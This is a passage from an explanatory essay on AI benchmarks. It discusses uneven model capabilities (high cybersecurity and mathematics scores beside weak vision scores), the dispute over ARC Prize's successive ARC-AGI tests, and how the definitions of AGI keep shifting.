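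Another reply is that models lack general intelligence but could still be dangerous, because a model needs only the abilities relevant to a particular kind of harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath. It scored only 73.9% on the vision families in *Humanity's First Exam*. Models read code as text, so difficulty with pictures would do little to stop one from finding a flaw in a program.

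GPT-5.6 Sol was an even clearer case in July. It could solve open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8% on the official test of small games. Anyone judging its mathematical ability by the game score would have badly underestimated it.

This reply does not show that warnings about superintelligence are correct. Many of those warnings concern systems that outdo people at almost everything, including physical tasks. Poor vision could delay such systems, so simple failures are relevant to predicting when they might arrive. The failures are much less relevant to whether a model could cause serious harm through software alone. They can also cause harm themselves when people trust a model with a task that looks too easy to get wrong.

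### The goalpost dispute

ARC Prize has released a harder test each time models have done well on the last one, and critics accuse it of moving the goalposts. One user in the Hacker News discussion suggested that this was why the series was on its third version and would soon have a fourth. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027.

ARC Prize responds that the series was always supposed to change. *ARC-AGI-3*, which appeared months before Astra's success, says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, which it calls "definitionally a moving target". Chollet had also given a fixed end point in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, new tests are a way to check whether such tasks still exist.

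The organisation has also encouraged the other reading by putting "AGI" in the name of its tests, and *ARC-AGI-3* says the official leaderboard should help the public sense how close models are to human-level general intelligence. A score on one test cannot show how close they are if the test contains only what current models find hard. If every model scores near zero on a new version, that shows a gap exists, but not that it is as wide as the previous gap.

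How long each test lasts may be a better sign of whether the gap is shrinking. ARC-AGI-1 appeared in 2019, and no system passed 85% on its semi-private puzzles until o3 five years later. Models reached that level in about a year on ARC-AGI-2 and in six months on ARC-AGI-3, though on ARC-AGI-3 only with the adapter. Developers also spend far more on AI than in 2019 and focus more on these tests, so the times are not shorter only because tasks that are easy for humans but hard for models have become harder to find.

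People who say that AGI has arrived, or soon will, also change their definitions. Users in the Hacker News discussion cite two from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. One defines AGI as the equivalent of a median human whom a company could hire as a remote co-worker. In the other, from 2023, he said he would not consider the mission complete unless an AI could discover new physics, which most remote workers could not do. Alberto complains that AI companies have replaced intelligence with economic measures, such as doing 80% of an average office worker's job or earning $200 billion in revenue.

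ARC-AGI-4 may give the critics a stronger case. According to Faisal, it will focus on an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. At least some untrained people could do the tasks in the earlier tests on a first try. If most people can't do the new ones, ARC Prize will be comparing AI with inventors instead of the public, and a model's failure will no longer show that it lacks an ordinary human ability.
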